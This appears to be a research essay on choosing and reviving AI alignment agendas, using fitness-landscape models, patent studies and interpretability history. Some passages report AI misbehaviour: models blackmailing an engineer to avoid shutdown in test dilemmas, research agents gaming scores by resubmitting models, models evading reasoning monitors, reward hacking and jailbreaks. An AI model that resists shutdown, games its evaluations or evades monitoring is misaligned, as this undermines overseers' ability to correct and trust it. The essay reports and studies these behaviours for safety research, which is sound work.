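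Neutrality can come from the measurement. If two versions of a model both misbehave in none of the test cases, they are assigned the same height even if one is much safer. Vuculescu and colleagues cite simulations in which neutrality helped searchers on rugged landscapes but slowed them on smooth ones.

Their second argument is that difficulty depends on how people search. Suppose a team in the three-choice example always changes two choices at once. Starting from 000, it can go straight to the best approach, 011. Starting from 100, it can reach only 010, 001 and 111, none of which scores above the 0.55 it began with. The heights are the same in both cases, but two-change moves split the landscape into halves with no route between them. Vuculescu and colleagues found the same split in a landscape with eight choices.

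They also studied H-XOR, a problem made of blocks inside larger blocks. Several ways of completing a small block look equally good until the searcher sees how the blocks fit together. With eight choices, a searcher who changes one at a time faces 16 local peaks. Two of the researchers watched how people tackled the problem, listed the moves those people made, and wrote a program that moved whole blocks in the same ways. The landscape was much smoother for this program.

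People rarely change only one choice at a time. In the experiments that Vuculescu and colleagues cite, participants changed about 2.5 on average. An estimate of ruggedness for alignment research should therefore use the changes that researchers actually make, and it could go out of date as they learn which parts work together. For example, a theory that explains why two techniques depend on each other would make it obvious to adopt both at once, when that change had been difficult before.

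### Interdependence in patented inventions

The best-known attempt to estimate interdependence for real inventions is Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson's *Technology as a Complex Adaptive System* (2001). The US patent office files each patent under one or more subclasses, and Fleming and Sorenson treated these as the invention's components. They reasoned that components that inventors had combined with many others were probably easy to combine, while those that appeared in only a few combinations were probably more interdependent.

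Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing (2016), in *Innovation through exaptation and its determinants*, use the same measure and give its formulas:

ease of recombination of a subclass = number of other subclasses it has appeared with / number of earlier patents in it

interdependence of a patent = number of its subclasses / sum of their ease scores

Suppose a patent has two subclasses, each with 100 earlier patents. One has appeared with 80 other subclasses and the other with 20. Their ease scores are 0.8 and 0.2, so the patent's interdependence is 2/(0.8 + 0.2), or 2. If both had appeared with 80 others, the patent's interdependence would be 1.25.

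Fleming and Sorenson's study drew on more than 200 years of patent records, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation*. They found that inventors had the most success improving technologies with intermediate interdependence. Similarly, in Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations, the peaks climbers reached were highest when K was small but above zero.

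*Industries' Potential for Interdependency and Profitability* reports a similar pattern in firms' profitability, which was highest at intermediate interdependence. Its measure of interdependence also uses how often pieces of knowledge appear together, based on more than 1.93 million patents granted between 1901 and 1996.

The measure has a serious weakness, though. Broekel (2019), in *Using structural diversity to measure the complexity of technologies*, points out that a combination may be rare because nobody would buy the product. It may also be rare because a component has few uses. Neither reason has much to do with how hard the parts are to combine, and without an independent measure of complexity we can't easily tell how much this matters.

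Researchers also disagree about whether inventors search the way the NK model assumes. According to Vuculescu and colleagues, Fleming and Sorenson concluded that inventors rely more on intelligent recombination than on small local changes. Earlier studies had tested particular predictions of the model, with mixed results. Ganco (2017), in *NK model as a representation of innovative search*, tested the full set against patent data. The fit was imperfect, but Vuculescu and colleagues read the results as support for the model with local search. The patent evidence makes it plausible that interdependence matters for invention, but it doesn't provide a value of K that researchers could apply to another field.

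### What carries over to research papers

An analyst could try the same method on alignment papers by labelling each one with the techniques it uses and counting which techniques appear together. The first problem is that there are too few papers. If the analyst gave each of the roughly 800 items in Arb Research's 2025 review three labels from a list of 50, the items would contain 2,400 pairs of labels, or about two for each of the 1,225 possible pairs. A few popular combinations would account for many of the 2,400, so a large share of the possible pairs would probably never appear, and the analyst couldn't tell which of those were unworkable and which nobody had tried.

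Broekel's objection also applies more strongly to alignment research. Interpretability tools and mathematical guarantees may seldom appear in the same paper because few people know both subjects, or because no funder has asked for the combination. Failed combinations are mostly missing from the published record, as Arb Research's two-entry list of inactive agendas suggests. Alignment papers also often describe one part of an approach and leave the rest to others, whereas a patent describes a complete invention.

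The analyst would also need a measure of success. *TastyBench*, which tests whether language models can predict which research will be useful, ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations, partly because this favours improvements that other researchers can reuse. For alignment, that is also a drawback, because a community that settles early on one approach will keep citing it whether or not a better one exists.

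Fast-growing citations might still help answer narrower questions, such as whether papers that combine distant techniques have more variable results than papers that refine a single technique. The Kauffman model predicts this pattern for heights on the landscape, so the comparison would test the model's relevance to alignment, though it would not estimate K.

MIT Sloan Management Review suggests some informal signs of a rugged landscape: inventors find it hard to explain exactly why something works, it works only in a small "sweet spot", and a small change can ruin the whole system. Many alignment researchers would recognise the first sign, but it also appears in any young field, rugged or not.

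### Changing choices singly and in pairs

Experiments would give better evidence than publication records, because the experimenter decides which combinations to try. A modest version could go like this:

1. Pick one alignment method that already works, and list its choices with two options for each. For a training method, these might include whether the examples explain the reasons for good behavior and whether the training includes fictional stories.
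2. Train the original version, every version with one change, and every version with two. With ten choices, that is 1 + 10 + 45, or 56 versions.
3. Do this on several base models, and train each version at least twice from different random starting points.
4. Score every version on several tests, including some that played no part in developing the method.
5. For each pair of choices, calculate how far the effect of changing both differs from the sum of the separate effects.

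With three base models and two repeats, this takes 336 training runs. That is a lot for an academic group but feasible on small models, especially if AI agents run the experiments.

The interaction between two choices is

height with both changes − height with only the first − height with only the second + height with neither

In the three-choice example, starting from 000, this gives:

| Pair of changes | Sum of separate effects | Effect of both together | Interaction |
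|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles and internal checks | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| Written principles and proofs | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Internal checks and proofs | −0.05 | +0.40 | +0.45 |

The large interaction in the last row would reveal the best approach, which isn't surprising because filling in this table takes seven of the eight possible versions. With ten choices, the 56 versions needed would be about 5 per cent of the landscape, all close to the starting point. To learn about the rest, a team would have to repeat the exercise from other starting points, some of them well outside current practice.

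Developers already do part of this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as a scenario in which a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. One successful training set took six steps to produce, and the model trained on it misbehaved about 1 per cent of the time. Leaving out the step in which Claude improved the prompts raised this rate to 2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error, while leaving out the final rewriting of the answers raised it to 19 per cent.

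These two results give the heights of two neighbours of the full method, one almost level with it and the other far below. Showing an interaction would also require the result with both steps removed. Kutasov and colleagues say that the gains from documents, high-quality conversations and varied training environments "stack", and that training on documents about Claude's principles interacts positively with later reinforcement learning. If the gains from different methods generally add up, this part of the landscape is fairly smooth.

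However, whether gains add up depends on the scale. Suppose the original method misbehaves 60 per cent of the time, either of two changes alone cuts that to 20 per cent, and both together cut it to 6.7 per cent. On a ratio scale there is no interaction, because each change divides the rate by three whether or not the other is present. In percentage points, each change alone gains 40 but the two together gain only 53, which looks like a strong negative interaction. The team should choose the scale before seeing the results, preferably one that reflects how much harm each level of misbehavior would do.

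Turning interactions into a value of K isn't straightforward either. In the NK model, two choices can interact because one affects the other's contribution, or because both affect a third's. With K = 2, a typical choice could interact with as many as six others. A team that used that count as K would make the landscape look much more rugged than it is, so the neighbour correlation is a better basis for estimating K.

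### How noise imitates ruggedness

Suppose a team trains the same version twice and gets two different scores. Similar variation in the scores of neighbouring approaches would make equally good ones appear to differ, and the landscape would look more rugged than it is.

The size of the effect depends on the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of the variation between them that comes from real differences between approaches. If errors are independent, the measured correlation between neighbours is

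true correlation × reliability

For N = 10, the correlation between neighbours is 0.9 − 0.1K. If K = 2, the true correlation is 0.7. With a reliability of 0.5, the team would measure 0.35, which corresponds to a K of 5.5.

| True K | Apparent K at reliability 0.8 | Apparent K at reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

With noisy scores, even a landscape with a single peak and no interactions looks fairly rugged. In the K = 2 example, noise reduces the apparent correlation length from 2.8 changes to about 1. A team whose approach is half a standard deviation above average, using the shortcut for the best search distance, would then search one change away instead of the two implied by the true correlation.

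A team can correct this bias by training and scoring each version twice. The correlation between the two sets of scores is the reliability, and dividing the neighbour correlation by it removes the bias. With a neighbour correlation of 0.35 and a reliability of 0.5, this gives 0.7 again. Averaging four runs of each version would raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8.

Comparing the correlation at different distances provides a second check. Noise lowers the correlation by the same proportion at every distance, whereas ruggedness makes it fall more steeply as distance increases. With K = 2 and a reliability of 0.5, the measured correlation is 0.35 at one change and 0.23 at two. With K at about 5.5 and noise-free scores, it would also be 0.35 at one change, but only about 0.10 at two.

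Correcting the bias doesn't remove the uncertainty. Suppose a team scores 50 separate pairs of neighbours from random parts of the landscape, and the true K is 2. With perfect scores, its 95 per cent range for K would be roughly 0.6 to 3.4. If the scores had a reliability of 0.5, the corrected range would be 0 to about 7. That covers everything from a single smooth hill to a landscape where step-by-step search is nearly useless, so a small experiment with noisy tests would not settle any argument about strategy.

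Errors that neighbouring methods share, by contrast, make the landscape look smoother than it is. If similar methods all teach models to recognise a particular test and behave well in it, they will all score high, and that region will look like a broad, smooth hill. Repeating the measurements won't help, because the same error will appear each time.

### Is the measured height the one that matters?

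Kutasov and colleagues found something close to this. They first trained models on thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas that resembled the test. Misbehavior on the test fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples that also contained good ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1 per cent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, which look for a wider range of problems.

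A quite different training set, in which the model advised users who faced dilemmas but never faced one itself, worked better. It matched the best test score with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model had the best overall result in the audit. Two approaches with the same test score can therefore have quite different heights. A team that looked only at the test would have had no reason to switch from the first approach.

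The same thing happened in released models. After training on dilemmas like those in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on cases like the test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

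An audit is only another measure, and it covers a limited set of failures. But the comparison suggests a useful addition to the experiment with single and paired changes. The neuroevolution study calculated correlations along the same walk on both training and test data. An alignment team could similarly calculate interactions from the tests that guided development, and again from held-out tests. If the two sets of results disagreed, at least one would be a poor guide to the landscape of safety.

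Many alignment proposals can't get even a doubtful score, because nobody has built a system to test them on. For these, the only available measure of height may be expert opinion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to compare research proposals and turned their preferences into a benchmark of 92 pairs. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark uses only preferences they reported holding strongly. Even so, the estimated agreement among humans was 77 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

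The best AI model agreed with the researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time. This is barely distinguishable from guessing, because the margin of error with 92 pairs is about 10 percentage points. A landscape whose heights came from AI models' opinions would therefore currently be mostly noise. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark because automating safety research will require models to judge ideas that are hard to verify.

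A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the best model wrote very little and couldn't search the web. More time might well improve both results. The larger problem would remain, because agreement among experts only measures their preferences, and nobody yet knows which proposals would make advanced AI safer.

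### Searching where measurement is easy

John Wentworth, who treats independent agreement between researchers as a good sign, has also accused the field of favoring problems where progress is easy to see. In Wentworth's view, people who work on the hardest parts of alignment have little to show for it, so they leave or move to easier problems. The staffing figures are consistent with this, since iterative alignment, where a team can see a score change within days, has far more people than theory. But AI companies would pay for much of the iterative work even without this effect, because it improves their products.

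A defender of measurable work can answer that search without feedback is hardly search at all. MIT Sloan Management Review gives the example of Thomas Edison, who tried about 1,000 combinations of filaments, voltages and bulb shapes while developing the light bulb. He could try so many because his test, how long the bulb stayed lit, was easy to run and obviously relevant.

Drug companies have had less success with the same strategy. They can test huge numbers of compounds on cells, but the results are a poor guide to how a drug will work in a person, so companies often find out that a drug fails only after an expensive clinical trial. Alignment tests on today's models look more like the cell tests, and there may be no equivalent of a clinical trial before the systems that matter are in use.

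Another reply is that researchers can expand what they are able to measure. When Kutasov and colleagues found that one test was misleading, they compared it with a broader audit and changed their methods. This works for failures that today's models can display, but not obviously for a system that can recognise every audit, which is the kind of case that worries people who share Wentworth's view.

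Theory can sometimes substitute for testing. *Science as a map in technological search* (Fleming and Sorenson, 2004) argues that scientific knowledge leads inventors more directly to useful combinations, helps them rule out others, and gives them a reason to continue after a failure. MIT Sloan Management Review adds that such knowledge is most valuable when the search landscape is rugged. For example, David Wong of Eli Lilly kept working on a group of compounds that later yielded Prozac, even though they had already disappointed other researchers, because a theory of how brain cells handle serotonin suggested that they should work.

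Wong's theory was eventually tested in patients, and theories that failed such tests are not famous. So the example supports funding theory where tests are poor, but not trusting it indefinitely without tests. Any estimate of ruggedness is also limited by the tests available. An experiment with 56 versions of a training method could help the team that uses the method decide how many things to change next. It would be very little help in deciding whether some of that team should switch from training methods to proofs, because no one can yet score the two on the same test.

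## How can a stalled agenda be told from one that needs more time?

A team can look at its record of which changes helped, even if it can't score a rival agenda on the same test as its own. Most changes near a local peak make things worse, so a falling share of successful changes suggests that the agenda is close to one.

A team can't tell from its failed changes how high other peaks are. In the three-choice example, changing any one choice gives a worse result from both 110, the lower peak, and 011, the best approach, so teams at the two peaks would have the same record of failures.

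The share of possible changes that help falls on a smooth landscape too. With 100 independent choices and a typical starting point, 50 changes help at first, then 49, then 48, until the team reaches the only peak. On a fully random landscape, the share roughly halves with each improvement and drops below 2 per cent after five. The speed of the fall is therefore a rough clue to ruggedness. But on the random landscape, an approach that beats all 100 of its neighbours is probably only around the top 1 per cent, which could leave about 10^28 better ones.

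A short run of failures is also weak evidence that an agenda has stalled. If one change in five still helps, ten changes in a row will all fail 11 per cent of the time. Thirty failures in a row rule out a success rate above about 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. A team that adjusts a training method on small models might run thirty trials in a week, but a group working on proofs might need more than ten years.

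### Four causes of slow progress

A local peak is only one possible reason for slow progress, and the others call for different responses.

| Cause | What the team would see | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Local peak | Many trials, with a falling share of successes | Changing several things at once |
| Costly experiments | Few trials, with a steady share of successes | More money, computing power or time |
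| Missing tool | Trials that keep failing for the same reason, or whose results nobody can interpret | Building the tool, or waiting until someone else does |
| Poor measure | Scores that improve while the method gets no more useful, or the reverse | A better measure, then a second look at old ideas |

The number of published improvements doesn't show which of these causes is responsible. Suppose one team runs four experiments a year, another runs 100, and each has one success. Both publish one improvement a year, but the first team probably needs a bigger budget and the second probably needs a different idea. An outsider could tell them apart only by seeing the failed experiments, which papers usually leave out.

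A poor measure can also make a team appear stuck at a local peak, because helpful changes don't raise the score. Rescoring old trials with a different measure is a check that takes little work. If the ranking changes a lot, the team may have been rejecting good ideas.

### The hot stove effect

Stopping too early can cause a more lasting error than stopping too late. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) argued that people and organisations seem to avoid risk and resist change because they learn by repeating what has worked for them. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either.

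Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that learners who overrate an option keep trying it and discover their mistake, while those who underrate one stop trying it and so never find out.

Suppose a new approach is better than the established one by half the standard deviation of the noise in a single trial. The field drops the new approach for good as soon as its average result falls below that of the old one. It would then drop the better approach after the first trial 31 per cent of the time, and 47 per cent of the time overall. If the new approach were worse by the same amount, lucky early results might keep it going for a while, but the field would always drop it eventually.

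Denrell extends the argument to learners who try a seemingly inferior option less often instead of dropping it. Their beliefs are biased too, so an agenda that shrinks to a few people may be misjudged in the same way as one that closes.

If another team gave every failed approach one fresh trial, the chance of losing the better approach at the first stage would fall from 31 to 10 per cent. This would require one extra trial for every approach the field drops, including the many that should be dropped. The second trial also has to be independent, since repeating a badly designed test would repeat the error.

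### When new models change the landscape

An approach can become better or worse without anyone working on it, because AI models change. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is a current example. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These changes make monitoring written reasoning less useful and probably make methods that examine a model's internals more useful.

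The management researchers Hart Posen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 2012 that exploring more isn't always the right response to change. Change makes an organisation's existing knowledge less valuable, but if change continues, it will soon do the same to whatever the organisation learns next. Under some conditions, the organisation does better by making fuller use of what it already knows.

For example, suppose a new agenda takes two years to develop and is 0.10 lower than the old one in each of those years. After that, it is 0.10 higher each year until a new type of model makes both agendas obsolete. If that happens five years after the switch, switching loses 0.20 and gains 0.30. If it happens after three years, switching loses 0.20 and gains only 0.10.

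The argument is weaker if the new knowledge still applies after the change. A method that works on several generations of models remains useful, so rapid change favours agendas that depend on features those generations share. A single large change, unlike constant change, gives researchers a good reason to retest ideas that failed on older models, because they will have time to use what they find.

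*Cautious Exploitation* distinguishes how organisations update their beliefs from how much they choose to explore. When a new model appears, an alignment team can trust its old results less without moving anyone to a new agenda. Rerunning its most important experiments on the new model would show whether a move is worth considering.

### Interpretability's return to neurons

Interpretability researchers have recently gone back to studying individual neurons, the units in a network that each produce one number at a time. Many of them had given up this approach. Anthropic (2023) had argued that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand, because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks run out of neurons and pack unrelated concepts together.

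Many researchers therefore turned to sparse coding, particularly sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that represents the first network's internal activity as a combination of many candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these features helped with the practical task of detecting harmful requests. They expected a detector using a few meaningful features to cope better with unfamiliar prompts than one using all of the network's raw activity. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, some of which contained new jailbreaks (wordings that try to get past a model's safeguards).

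The results were the opposite of what they expected:

- A linear probe, which is a simple classifier that uses all the raw activity, scored above 0.99 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.
- A detector with a single feature couldn't even fit the training examples.
- Detectors with about 20 features fitted the training examples but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts.
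- Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoders also lost relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on an autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity, the probe's score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The features did help the team notice a flaw in the data, which was that only the harmless examples contained questions. Correcting such flaws probably helped the linear probe as well.

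Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better detectors than an ordinary probe, so a failure on this test is only weak evidence of whether the features match real concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the team had changed its mind because of several failed applications and known flaws in the features, as well as this experiment. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match autoencoders on several tasks, although they didn't rule out other uses. Two members of the DeepMind team worked on that study too, so the two results aren't fully independent.

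The DeepMind team lowered the priority of improving autoencoders, but said it might return to this work if it found an especially important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the main flaws. In December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it announced a broader move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Other groups kept working on autoencoders, and Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* included a new type.

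Meanwhile, neurons began to look like a better unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits, which are small sets of components that account for a particular behavior. The main test was whether a model chose "are" over "is" after a plural subject. In earlier comparisons, circuits made of neurons had seemed much larger than circuits made of autoencoder features.

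Arora and colleagues made the circuits about 100 times smaller by measuring a layer's neurons before the network mixed them together, whereas earlier work had measured the layer's output after this step. They then closed the remaining gap with autoencoders by using a better estimate of how much each neuron affects the answer. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behavior almost perfectly in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

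In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the original evidence against neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately, and that only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

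The two figures come from different models, tools and definitions of "one job", so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and attributes the old results mainly to weak tools and design faults in the networks. The image model allows a cleaner comparison because its size and training data stayed the same. With ordinary improvements to its design, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99 per cent.

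In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested related claims on another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations for each piece of text raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents described what individual neurons do, and a judge model using these descriptions was 95 per cent accurate at distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random text. Some neurons still had several unrelated functions.

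In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the word "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

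Neurons that people can understand aren't necessarily useful for safety. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A similar comparison counted against autoencoders in 2025. But neurons can be used without training anything first, and they steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did.

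It is also unclear how well the results will hold for larger models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each piece of text to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This suggests that a full explanation of a model's answer may get longer as models grow. It doesn't test Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate, because a model could use many neurons that each have one clear function. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether these methods work on unpublished designs, though at least some of the work probably carries over.

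Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its goal of breaking models down completely into understandable parts. Lindsey wrote on 3 December that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey first argues that this work is urgent, because written reasoning is becoming less reliable as a way to monitor models and investigators need to know why models have misbehaved in recent incidents. A team could make this change even if its long-term agenda were going well, so the change is weak evidence that the agenda has stalled.

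### Was interpretability on a local peak?

Researchers seem to have returned to studying neurons mostly because of a change in measurement. Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits by measuring at a different point in the same network, and Shone and Dunlap made sense of the "John" neuron once they looked at its output. Autoencoder research also had a measurement problem. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that how well an autoencoder reconstructs a network's activity may be a poor guide to its usefulness, so researchers could have improved that score for years without getting a more useful tool.

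Some evidence suggests that autoencoders were on a local peak. Smith and colleagues tried several ways to train them on chat data, and all worked about equally well. But the team thought noise might have hidden real differences. They also pointed to Matryoshka autoencoders, a fairly small change in training that had made substantial progress on known flaws. If small changes still help, the agenda probably isn't on a peak, at least by that measure.

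Arora and colleagues also built on tests and code from earlier research on autoencoder circuits, so the years spent on autoencoders may have helped make neurons worth studying again.

The hot stove effect would explain why the correction took so long. Neurons did badly in early tests, most researchers moved on, and few people were left to discover that neurons were better than their early results suggested. Tigges and colleagues list several groups that continued to study neurons, so the history fits Denrell's case of fewer trials better than it fits complete abandonment.

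One case can't show how often agendas stall for these reasons. Interpretability tools, measures and models all changed between 2023 and 2026, and no second field stayed with neurons for comparison. People also notice this case because the reversal was dramatic. Agendas that researchers dropped for good reasons and never revived attract much less attention. The newest neuron results are only weeks old, and none measures how much the work would reduce the risk from advanced AI.

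### When to continue, pause or revive an agenda

The observable conditions in the table are inferences from the models and the interpretability case, and nobody has tested them as rules for managing research.

| Decision | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Continue | A steady share of trials succeeds, even if there are few trials. Improvements also appear on tests that played no part in development. |
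| Pause | About thirty sound trials in a row have failed, including some that changed two or three things. Independent teams have failed on different tasks where simple methods worked. |
| Revive | A new tool, measure or type of model removes the reason for the pause. Trials become much cheaper. |

For agendas where thirty trials would take decades, it makes more sense to look at why each trial failed. If each failure has a different cause that researchers can usually fix, the agenda may just need time. If the same obstacle keeps causing failures, the next grant should probably go towards removing it.

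A team that pauses an agenda should write down which experiments failed, on which models, by which measure, and what it thinks went wrong. It should also keep the code and data usable so that others can rerun the experiments. Smith and colleagues did part of this by publishing their negative results and saying what might lead them to resume the work. Shone and Dunlap show how useful such a record can be, since they listed three objections that had led researchers away from neurons and retested each one.

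Some retests should happen on a schedule, because an agenda that nobody works on produces no evidence that the field was wrong about it. One small trial for each new generation of models might be enough. If each useless agenda has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, a funder who retests 20 of them should expect one false success. Requiring a second, independent success before reviving an agenda would reduce the expected number to 0.05.

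## Do automated researchers change the balance?

Few teams have the staff to retest old agendas on every new model, but AI agents could now do much of this work. An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and evaluates research with little human direction. In a search model, automation changes several quantities at once:

- **Cost per trial.** An agent can write the code for an experiment and run it for a few dollars plus computing time.
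- **Number of searchers.** A team can run many copies of an agent in parallel.
- **Reach.** An agent that has read papers from several fields may be able to change more choices at once.
- **Similarity.** Copies of the same model tend to have similar ideas and make similar mistakes.
- **Quality of evaluation.** Agents can run more tests than people have time for, but they can also find ways to score well without making anything safer.

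### Cheap trials and unreliable scores

If scores are reliable, cheap trials make refinement attractive because each success becomes the starting point for the next trial. In the earlier comparison based on Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations, a climb of fewer than 2,800 trials ended higher than the same number of random draws would. That climb could cost $2.8 million at $1,000 a trial but at most $28,000 at $10 a trial, so a team could run a hundred climbs from different starting points for the former price of one.

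When each trial takes few resources, it also becomes practical to try approaches that are unlikely to succeed. In the earlier example of a team that had to reach a minimum height, the best single attempt had a 1.3 per cent chance of success. With 100 such attempts, each independent, the chance of at least one success is 73 per cent.

But the attempts have to be independent. If the quality of any two proposals has correlation c, perhaps because they share an assumption, the expected advantage of the best proposal over the average is multiplied by √(1 − c). With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 proposals is only about as good as the best of 16 independent ones.

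Unreliable scores cause a different problem, because the more approaches a team tries, the more likely the winner was lucky. The table shows the results when a team keeps the highest-scoring of many approaches and half of the variation in scores is noise. Heights are in standard deviations above the average candidate.

| Approaches tried | True height with perfect scores | Apparent height with noisy scores | True height with noisy scores |
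|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

More trials still help, but they also push the winner's score further above its true height. If agents can exploit a flaw in the test, extra trials may not help at all.

Automation also reduces human work by the largest proportion where a computer can do the scoring. Suppose a new training method takes nine hours to develop and one to assess, while a proposal for mathematical guarantees takes nine hours to develop and nine to assess. At first, the proposal takes 1.8 times as much human work as the training method. If agents take over all the development but people still do the assessment, it takes nine times as much. A field that shifts its effort to wherever the required work has fallen most could therefore do more refinement, even though distant trials also take less work than before.

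### Reducing ten measurable failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested automated researchers on ten alignment failures that are easy to score. These were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on open models that are small by current standards, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

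For each failure, the search went like this:

1. Four agents reviewed the literature and wrote a shared guide to existing methods.
2. Five other agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. An AI monitor checked the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it.
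5. The agent posted the result and code to a shared forum, then started again.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every one to score above zero. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

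The highest-scoring methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they almost always held in audits where another AI made up new situations.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of about 150. The result is still striking given the costs. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960 in model fees, at about $4 an hour each, plus computing time for training. A single human idea could cost $1,200 at the $150 an hour paid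 to the researchers.

Other results suggest that the later part of the search achieved less than the scores imply. On a ten-point audit scale where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, a method from the middle of the rankings scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7, with the difference between the last two within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the middle method improved the score by 6.2 points and the winner improved it by 6.6. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they can't tell whether the returns really level off.

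Results transferred much worse when the agents worked on a single prompt injection benchmark. Their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but on two other prompt injection benchmarks it closed 2 per cent of the gap and widened it by 12 per cent, respectively.

The checks in the main experiment also failed to detect a decline in how well the models followed instructions. Their scores fell in all ten cases, by as much as 12 points, but each drop was within the margin of error that the check allowed. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in most of these the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. They didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks, and the method can't be used for failures that nobody has learned to measure.

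### Refinement or new approaches?

Every method in the experiment trained a model to behave better on tests. This is already the largest alignment agenda, so for the field as a whole, the experiment refined existing work.

The agents mostly stayed close to published methods. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95 per cent used preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. For deception, the best human idea and the best AI idea were very similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it.

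Even so, small adjustments don't explain all of the gains. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with restrictions on what the agents could change:

| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on example answers, with any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training to match the answer probabilities of a fixed copy of the model | 18.7% |
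| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

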